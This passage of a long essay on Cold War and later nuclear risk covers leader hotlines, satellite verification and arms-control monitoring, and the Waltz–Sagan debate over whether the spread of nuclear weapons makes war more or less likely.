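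Before Kennedy had answered Khrushchev's first letter, Moscow radio broadcast a second, which demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter was the real offer, and some wondered whether Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him. Broadcasting the letter saved hours, but it also made the demand public and so harder to drop. The next day Kennedy answered another broadcast message before he had the official text, as he wrote in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

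Part of what the Americans took for a Soviet offer may not have come from the Soviet government. On 26 October John Scali, an ABC News correspondent, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington. Scali reported that Feklisov had proposed removing the missiles under United Nations inspection in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Kennedy's advisers used Scali's report to interpret Khrushchev's letter, which was vaguer.

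Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found that Moscow had probably not initiated the proposal. In his own cable, Feklisov attributed the idea to Scali and described him as thinking aloud. Each man credited the other for decades afterwards. The misunderstanding was lucky because it made the Americans more hopeful about a settlement close to the one they got.

Robert Kennedy's secret talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, were more reliable because both men spoke for their governments. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* says Kennedy gave him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House. Privacy also made a concession possible. Khrushchev's *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) repeats Robert Kennedy's explanation that the president could not easily discuss the Turkish bases in public, because NATO had formally approved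 them. American officials kept denying that there had been a deal, according to the National Security Archive.

### What the hotline was

In 1958, Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

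The hotline linked teleprinter stations in Washington and Moscow by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. In 1965 a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable. Each government wrote in its own language and prepared the coding tapes for its own messages. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the negotiators rejected a telephone because it would have made leaders depend on rapid translation, whereas text gave them time to read and think. Satellite circuits, fax and email came later.

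### June 1967

American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the 19 messages that Premier Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged from 5 to 10 June.

Moscow had not used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. Kosygin's first message was vague and mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, though Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon infer that Soviet leaders had drafted it beforehand, perhaps to gain time for their allies, but they allow that Moscow may not have known how the war was going.

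The next day the two governments were slower than the hotline. The Soviet leadership apparently settled its position by 3 a.m. but did not send it until more than ten hours later. Johnson's reply reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors had begun meeting in New York, so the American ambassador passed on its contents himself. A Soviet deputy foreign minister, in a hurry, called New York on an open telephone line.

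Some messages did what the hotline's designers had intended. Soviet media had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and Johnson told Kosygin to check, since "you know where our carriers are". Johnson could easily have made this claim even if it were false, but Moscow could easily check it. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed his claim, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to explain what the United States was doing, and Moscow passed the information to Egypt.

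On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin threatened to take all necessary actions, "including military", unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson made no threat in reply and said that Israel was about to stop. But Miller reports that he also ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast, so a show of force accompanied the reassuring message. Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights, and it halted its advance. A KGB officer was supposed to find out over lunch with an American official how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but they met too late to affect the exchange.

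### October 1973

Six years later, Egypt and Syria were again at war with Israel. On 23 October 1973, Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire, and hinted that Washington was behind it. His *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) reached Washington at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon's reply went out 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m. The exchange was much faster than those of 1962, but it did not settle the dispute.

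The more dangerous message came the next night by ordinary telephone, when Dobrynin dictated it to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. In the *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and said that if Washington refused he would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". At 11:41 p.m. the United States raised its forces, including nuclear units, to DEFCON 3.

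Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, calls this an overreaction on both sides. According to a former Soviet official, Brezhnev added the sentence about unilateral steps himself, and nobody in the Soviet leadership planned to intervene or expected a military response. Soviet leaders also seem to have had out-of-date reports from the front, so they believed Israel was mounting a major attack when the Americans believed the front was quiet. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, likewise blames bad crisis management more than a Soviet plan. Nixon later wrote that he had asked for a firm reaction, but according to Burr, he was absorbed in the Watergate scandal and did not see the letter until the next day.

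### Rules and routine notices

The two governments also tried to agree in advance on how to behave. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred their warships from simulating attacks on each other and set signals for manoeuvring at close quarters. In the Basic Principles of the same year, they promised to avoid military confrontations. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, four months before the October alert, committed them to urgent consultations if nuclear conflict threatened. The naval rules were probably more useful than the broad promises, because a captain could tell whether he was following them.

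In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices required by arms control treaties, such as warnings of missile launches. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage crises as well. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with its Soviet counterpart in its first year, and that staff now test the line every two hours.

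On 11 September 2001, while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down, the American nuclear risk reduction centre told Russia that the United States had gone to DEFCON 3 and that this was not directed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, when the advance notice reached Russia's foreign ministry but not its defence ministry. They argue that sending the notice through the Russian centre would have prevented the alarm. That seems likely, since the centre was part of the defence ministry.

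### Do hotlines work?

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which the superpowers used the hotline during the Cold War, but only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars. Neither government has published a full list. No one can say how the same crises would have gone without the hotline. Governments that already want to avoid war are more likely both to install a hotline and to settle their crises peacefully.

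The hotline saved time, but leaders also used it to apply pressure. Kissinger recalled sending a message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Carter said he used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller still thinks a hotline is worth having as insurance. It might be most valuable for stopping a nuclear war that had already begun, but the defence scholar Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the equipment was not designed to survive one.

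China and the United States have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008. Freeman and McFarland list what happened when Americans tried to reach Chinese leaders or commanders through these and other channels.

| Year | Occasion | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
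| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the U.S. ambassador |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the U.S. election | A senior commander took General Mark Milley's call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the U.S. House, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defense secretary could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused a call |

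One explanation is that Chinese officials are afraid to speak to foreigners until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. That could explain the delay in 2001, but it fits 2023 less well, because the defence ministry said openly that Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a talk.

Freeman and McFarland also argue that Beijing sees the risk as leverage. Answering the telephone reduces the shared danger that brinkmanship relies on. Chinese leaders want American ships and aircraft to stay farther from China, and they think a hotline encourages American risk-taking, as a seatbelt encourages a driver to speed. In 2020, by contrast, they thought an American attack might be close and wanted reassurance that it wasn't.

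Russia and the United States have also let channels lapse when relations were bad. They suspended a high-level military dialogue in late 2021, a few months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and agreed to revive it in February 2026 after talks in Abu Dhabi. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the dialogue lets American commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, speak regularly with the Russian general staff. The risk reduction centres kept working throughout the break, perhaps because their messages were routine and technical.

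A channel is useful in a crisis only if a known person at the other end has authority or can quickly reach someone who does. Scali and Feklisov lacked that authority, and in October 1973 Brezhnev was writing to a president who may not have been reading his letters. Both governments must also want to be understood. The risk researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed a text-only link with China on which a junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it. This might help if officers are afraid to speak without permission, but not if Beijing wanted Washington to stay worried.

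## Satellites and mutual knowledge of arsenals

A hotline cannot verify what a government says about its arsenal. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, and the United States had few ways to check. American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956, but President Dwight Eisenhower allowed only about two dozen such flights because each one risked an incident. He stopped the flights after a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

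### The missile gap

In 1960, American agencies had the same thin evidence about Soviet intercontinental missiles, but their forecasts differed by a factor of four. A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records that the Air Force expected 200 missiles to be ready by mid-1961, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, let analysts count instead. The government passed it off as a scientific project called Discoverer. According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the first 13 missions returned no usable pictures. The next, on 18 August 1960, sent back a film capsule that an aircraft caught over the Pacific. The film covered 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the Soviet Union. The NRO's *CORONA*, a history by the agency that runs American spy satellites, notes that this mission used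 more film than all the earlier U-2 flights combined.

In June 1961, U.S. intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though Air Force intelligence dissented. The September estimate is reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

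| Estimate | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Analysts knew what to look for because the launch sites in the field resembled those at the Soviet test range. They thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. A large force was therefore very unlikely. They assumed new complexes had eight launchers each, so a force of 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in a well-covered area, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 0.2 percent.

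A later estimate, also published by the U.S. State Department, supported the new forecast. It put the number of working launchers at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

While Americans believed in the missile gap, they thought the Soviets had 200 missiles, which made American forces seem less likely to survive (a lower s) and a Soviet attack more likely (a higher f). President Johnson told an audience in March 1967 that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far off, and that the country had built things it did not need.

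Better knowledge of the two arsenals did not reassure Moscow. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, but its few intercontinental missiles stood at unprotected sites. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, said publicly that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as strong as the attacking force. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet nuclear strength, and historians often count this among his reasons for sending medium-range missiles to Cuba the next year.

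### From toleration to law

Soviet diplomats at first called satellite photography espionage, and in 1962 they asked the United Nations to ban it. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had photographic satellites of its own. It also had a weak legal case, since it had asked nobody's permission when Sputnik crossed other countries. The American government said very little about its satellites, because public boasting might have forced Moscow to object. Carter was the first president to officially acknowledge them, in 1978.

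The SALT I accords of May 1972 turned this toleration into law. They consisted of the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both allowed each country to check the other with "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites, radars and listening posts without naming any of them. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built under a roof could continue to do so.

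*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares SALT I with a similar American proposal for a freeze, which failed in 1964, and attributes the difference in outcome to better satellites. According to ASPRS, a professional society for aerial mapping, the CORONA programme's cameras could make out objects 25 to 40 feet across at the start and six feet across by the programme's end in 1972.

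*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. This is true of the number of missiles but not of what Soviet leaders meant to do with them, which Team B and its critics were still arguing about in 1976.

### What satellites could not count

Satellites can spot a missile silo because it takes months to dig and never moves. A submarine hides at sea, but satellites can photograph it in port and when it leaves the shipyard. The interim agreement could therefore set exact ceilings of 44 missile submarines with 710 launch tubes for the United States, and 62 modern submarines with 950 tubes for the Soviet Union.

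Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued to put more warheads on each missile.

Mobile missiles were the other difficulty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles that were small, truck-mounted and could be moved at night, so checking the ban required inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

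In the second round, American negotiators asked for permanent access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of any other missile. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

Later treaties extended inspection to warheads. Under New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. They chose a missile and counted the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design.

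### The price of being seen

A photograph that proves a country has 1,000 silos also shows an attacker where they are. The Space Policy Institute describes research by the historian Aaron Bateman on how reconnaissance technology helped the United States adopt more flexible nuclear and conventional targeting late in the Cold War. Detection is most damaging to mobile launchers, which depend on staying hidden.

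Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state can arm secretly while another watches. A secret programme costs c and has a chance x of succeeding in each period. Success would bring a gain of B, but everyone would then know about the new weapons. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability m. A state that gets caught loses V, the most that the deal can be worth to it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, it will keep the deal if

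(x + m(1 − x)) × V ≥ xB − c

Suppose that x is 0.1, V is 10 and c is 1. The watcher must then catch at least 44 percent of unfinished programmes if B is 60, and at least 89 percent if B is 100. A few hidden weapons would matter much more under a total ban on nuclear weapons than under a limit of 100 weapons, so a ban needs closer monitoring.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely allow. Inspectors learn things that would be useful in a war, and beyond some level of access the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. If the most access the inspected state can safely allow would let inspectors detect 70 percent of programmes, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

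Iraq after 1991 is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.

The Cold War cases are suggestive but harder to interpret. Between the two rounds of the INF talks, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and changed Soviet policy on much more than inspections, so comparing the rounds cannot isolate the effect of the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

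### Did satellites prevent wars?

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested whether reconnaissance satellites affect the likelihood of war, using data on military disputes with heavy casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. They wrote for the Lowy Institute that the finding held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

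Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites spy openly. A state that discovers a human spy can arrest him and repair the damage, but it can do little about a camera in orbit. An attacker knows that its preparations are visible, so it cannot count on surprise, and the defender has less reason to strike early out of fear. Satellites also help attackers, but they argue that when an advantage is obvious to everyone, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting.

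Most early owners of spy satellites also had nuclear weapons, so it is difficult to separate their effects. Losing the element of surprise also does not always stop an attacker. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine and that the size of the invasion it would need might make Putin hesitate, but he invaded the following month.

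### After New START

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack Russian bombers with drones. His complaint closely fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, though he had other reasons to pressure Washington.

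New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no other agreement limits American and Russian strategic arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August.

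Trump proposed a new accord when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and in October he said he was already negotiating with Russia and China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

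China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Xi's statement at Shenzhen did not repeat China's usual demand that the two countries make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That could be an opening for three-way reductions, but Trump said the same day that China wanted an American cut of 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping its build-up. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests another obstacle, since a country with fewer weapons risks more by revealing where they are.

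New START repeated the SALT I rules against interference and concealment, and those rules lapsed when the treaty expired. The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos and submarines from orbit. But either could now add warheads to its existing missiles, and the other would have trouble proving it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check the number of missiles fairly well, but not whether a country had added warheads to them.

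People outside government can now get these pictures too. According to a U.S. Air Force report cited in Wilson (2021), 38 countries had a total of 666 reconnaissance or remote sensing satellites in 2018, and companies were launching more. In 2021, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth used commercial images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in western China. The images showed the silos' locations and spacing, but not how many would hold missiles.

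## Two superpowers, and what more nuclear states would change

Hotlines, inspections and satellite counts are easier to arrange between two governments than among nine. Britain, France, China and a few others had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but none had an arsenal close to the American or Soviet one. Political scientists call a world with two dominant powers bipolar and one with several multipolar. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) credited the absence of great-power war to both bipolarity and nuclear weapons.

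### Why two rivals might be safer than several

In a bipolar world, each power knows who threatens it. When there are several great powers, an ally may later become an enemy, and each power may leave others to deal with a growing danger.

The superpowers also relied mainly on their own strength rather than on their allies. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's. A government can estimate one rival's forces more easily than it can guess which countries will fight on which side. Waltz thought this mattered because miscalculation causes wars. Before 1914, Germany expected to fight both France and Russia and planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise.

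A superpower with a single rival could still misjudge that rival's forces, as the United States did when it believed it was on the wrong side of a missile gap with the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimbala, 2017) notes that allies could also draw the superpowers into danger, as Israel and Egypt did in 1973. But that crisis did not become a superpower war, so it is evidence only that allies mattered.

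### Waltz's case for a slow spread

In his 1981 paper, subtitled "More May Be Better", Waltz argued that nuclear weapons would make new owners cautious for the same reason they had made the superpowers cautious. He thought small states could easily meet the requirements for deterrence.

Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and move, and an attacker has to destroy all of them. During the Cuban missile crisis, the U.S. Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee 100 percent.

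Small nuclear states would also make more believable threats, since they would be protecting themselves rather than distant allies. They could spend less on conventional forces and would have less reason to seize land for security. Waltz pointed out that even reckless rulers such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya became cautious when punishment threatened their rule. His argument required only that rulers be "sensitive to costs", as both men were.

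He favoured only a slow spread, which would give governments time to learn to live with the weapons. He accepted that a small state might one day use them, but thought the great powers would stay out and the damage would remain regional.

### Sagan's three requirements

Sagan (2003), in *More Will Be Worse*, replied that Waltz had confused what rational states should do with what real states will do. Governments act through large organisations that follow fixed routines, protect their budgets and often learn only after something goes wrong. Stable deterrence requires three things of them:

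- No state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons.
- Both build forces that can survive a first strike.
- Nobody uses a weapon by accident or without authority.

Sagan began with the United States because its armed forces were professional and under firm civilian control. If they had trouble meeting these requirements, other countries' forces would probably have more.

### Attacking before a rival is ready

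A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to grow stronger, and launches a pre-emptive strike because an attack seems about to happen. Waltz thought preventive strikes made little sense. A country without a bomb can rebuild what it loses, as he expected Iraq to do after Israel bombed its reactor in June 1981. If the country may already have a bomb, the attacker risks nuclear retaliation.

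Sagan found that senior American officers recommended preventive war against the Soviet Union for years. They tended to think war was coming anyway, preferred to attack first, and left the aftermath to politicians. In 1950 President Truman fired the head of the Air War College for advocating preventive war to the press. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome only if war came before the Soviets had plenty of atomic weapons.

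President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do after a victory that left starvation and no government from the Elbe to Vladivostok. American officers later favoured striking China's nuclear sites, and Soviet officers prepared to do so in 1969. Civilian leaders refused both times, and Sagan doesn't claim that the United States nearly attacked. He worries about what would happen where no civilian could refuse, and notes that the army had governed Pakistan for more than half its history.

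Later strikes fit his account less well. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Elected civilians ordered these attacks, and neither target country had a bomb yet. Waltz thought a strike at that stage would be least dangerous to the attacker.

### Forces that only look safe

Armed forces usually prefer buying more weapons to buying shelters for them. U.S. Navy leaders did not want to pay for the Polaris submarine missile, and in 1956 General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the Air Force's weapons. Both programmes needed pressure from civilians to get moving. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s, despite Soviet nuclear threats in 1969.

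Routines can also expose forces that seem well protected. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, which helped the U.S. Navy trail Soviet missile submarines. In June 1967 Egypt's air force was much larger than Israel's, but its dawn patrols always ended at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the Egyptian pilots were at breakfast, and destroyed most of their planes within hours.

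Waltz relied on the attacker's fear of missing a few weapons, but a single bad routine on the defender's side can expose all of them at once. His argument still has some force, because Israel could tolerate missing a few Egyptian planes but not a few nuclear bombs.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily follow, with tight coupling, where each step quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to stop. A large nuclear force has many interacting parts, and its designers couple them tightly so that it can retaliate before it is destroyed.

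Safety devices can add to the complexity. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling over its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a dead radio link meant a Soviet attack. The bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one of the weapons had exploded, the explosion would have looked to headquarters like confirmation of an attack.

Sagan adds that organisations learn little from such problems, because leaders blame operators and operators therefore hide mistakes. He describes three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis:

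- The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth on a test it had scheduled earlier. Nobody considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence.
- Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside approval. Someone altered the evidence before investigators saw it.
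- On 28 October, warning officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They learned that a test tape had caused the alarm only after no explosion occurred.

American commanders did not change the procedures involved, and they repeated many of the same risky operations during the alert of October 1973.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known near miss of the missile crisis took place on B-59, a Soviet submarine that the U.S. Navy was trying to force to the surface on 27 October 1962. B-59 was one of four submarines near Cuba that each carried a nuclear torpedo, but the Americans did not know about the torpedo. According to Peace News, the crew had heard no news for two days, the batteries were running down and the heat was unbearable.

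The familiar story comes from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept team. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, took the American practice depth charges for an attack and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, then persuaded him to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that the crucial moment came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew low over it with searchlights, firing their guns. In his account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

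There may have been two orders. The memoirs of two other officers, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used, describe one order given under water and another after surfacing. Accounts also differ on how far the second order got. Ketov said it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, while Peace News reports that the crew closed the torpedo tube doors afterwards.

None of these four men saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997. He did not say then that Savitsky had called for a nuclear torpedo or that he had stopped Savitsky. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived and concluded that he was at war. The commanders' draft report, written in December 1962, does not mention the incident.

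The other accounts agree that Savitsky wanted the torpedo prepared, a step short of firing it. Peace News says that he also needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer. The popular claim that Arkhipov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence. But the incident still shows the kind of danger Sagan has in mind, because the submarine could not contact Moscow while submerged, and the decision rested with a few exhausted men who misread what the Americans were doing.

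### Are new nuclear states more accident-prone?

Waltz asked why new nuclear states should find their weapons harder to control than the old ones had. Sagan answered that poor countries may build cruder weapons and that secret programmes get less scrutiny. United Nations inspectors thought one Iraqi design might explode if it fell off a desk. Sagan added that neighbouring states have only minutes to check a warning of attack, whereas the superpowers had hours when they relied on bombers.

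A leader who fears a surprise attack may also give officers permission to fire in advance. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi officers had orders to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. That January, American bombs set off such a large explosion at an ammunition bunker near Basra that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

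Political turmoil brings other risks. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China, partly to protect the weapons programme from radicals. The launch was dangerous even though the missile wasn't aimed at anyone, so Waltz's question about whom anyone in a civil war would aim a nuclear weapon at doesn't cover this risk.

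Waltz's best answer is that a small arsenal is simpler to control. This fits Perrow's theory, since a small arsenal has fewer parts that can interact in unexpected ways. The advantage may disappear if the state expands its arsenal or keeps its weapons ready to fire.

### India and Pakistan

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions at Kargil. India fought to retake them but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure, after hundreds of soldiers had died on each side.

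Waltz took Kargil as evidence that nuclear weapons limit wars even when they do not prevent them. He had written in 1981 that deterrence does not cover disputed land. That exception is reasonable, but it makes his theory less reassuring, because neighbours are most likely to fight over such land. Kargil also counts against his claim that nuclear weapons make weak states especially cautious, since Pakistan was the weaker side and started the fighting.

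Sagan saw the operation as an example of what can happen when an army is not under firm civilian control. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said the army had not fully informed him. Its chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied this. Sagan expected India and Pakistan to eventually use nuclear weapons against each other.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in May the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, but that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

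Optimists can point to those steps and to how quickly the fighting stopped, while pessimists can answer that Pakistani commanders might have mistaken the attacks on those bases for an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces. Nuclear states have fought each other, but so far their wars have stayed limited. The limits were looser in 2025 than in 1999, when Indian aircraft did not cross the line.

### Where Waltz and Sagan agree

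In *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, Knopf (2002) notes that optimists and pessimists judge the spread of nuclear weapons by the same three requirements. Both assume that states will not deliberately seek a nuclear war. Waltz and Sagan also agree that small arsenals have advantages. Waltz called American estimates of how much damage deterrence requires "absurdly high", and Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to keep very small forces with the weapons stored in separate pieces.

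The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* argues that Sagan concedes too much by implying that nuclear states would be safe if they were all well managed. Secure arsenals would still reward whichever government was more willing to risk war. In 1939 neither Britain nor Germany wanted to fight the other, and each hoped the other would give way over Poland. Nuclear weapons might have made each more confident that the other would back down.

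Knopf also warns against basing policy on whichever theory is right more often. Waltz could be right about nine new nuclear states out of ten, and the tenth might still fight a nuclear war.

### From one pair to thirty-six

With n nuclear states, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could fight. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 0.1 percent chance of nuclear war every year, independently of the others.

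| Nuclear states | Pairs | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 9 | 36 | 83% |

The last row is far too pessimistic, because most pairs, such as Britain and France, are not enemies. If only seven of the 36 pairs are serious rivals, the chance is about 30 percent. This estimate still assumes that each pair's risk does not change when more states get the bomb. Waltz thought extra nuclear states could strengthen deterrence, since a Soviet attack in Europe might bring retaliation from Britain or France even if the United States held back.

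Waltz even saw an advantage in having more suspects. He imagined that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to behave well in case another country blamed it for an anonymous attack. But the risk of being punished by mistake also raises f.

### Three large arsenals

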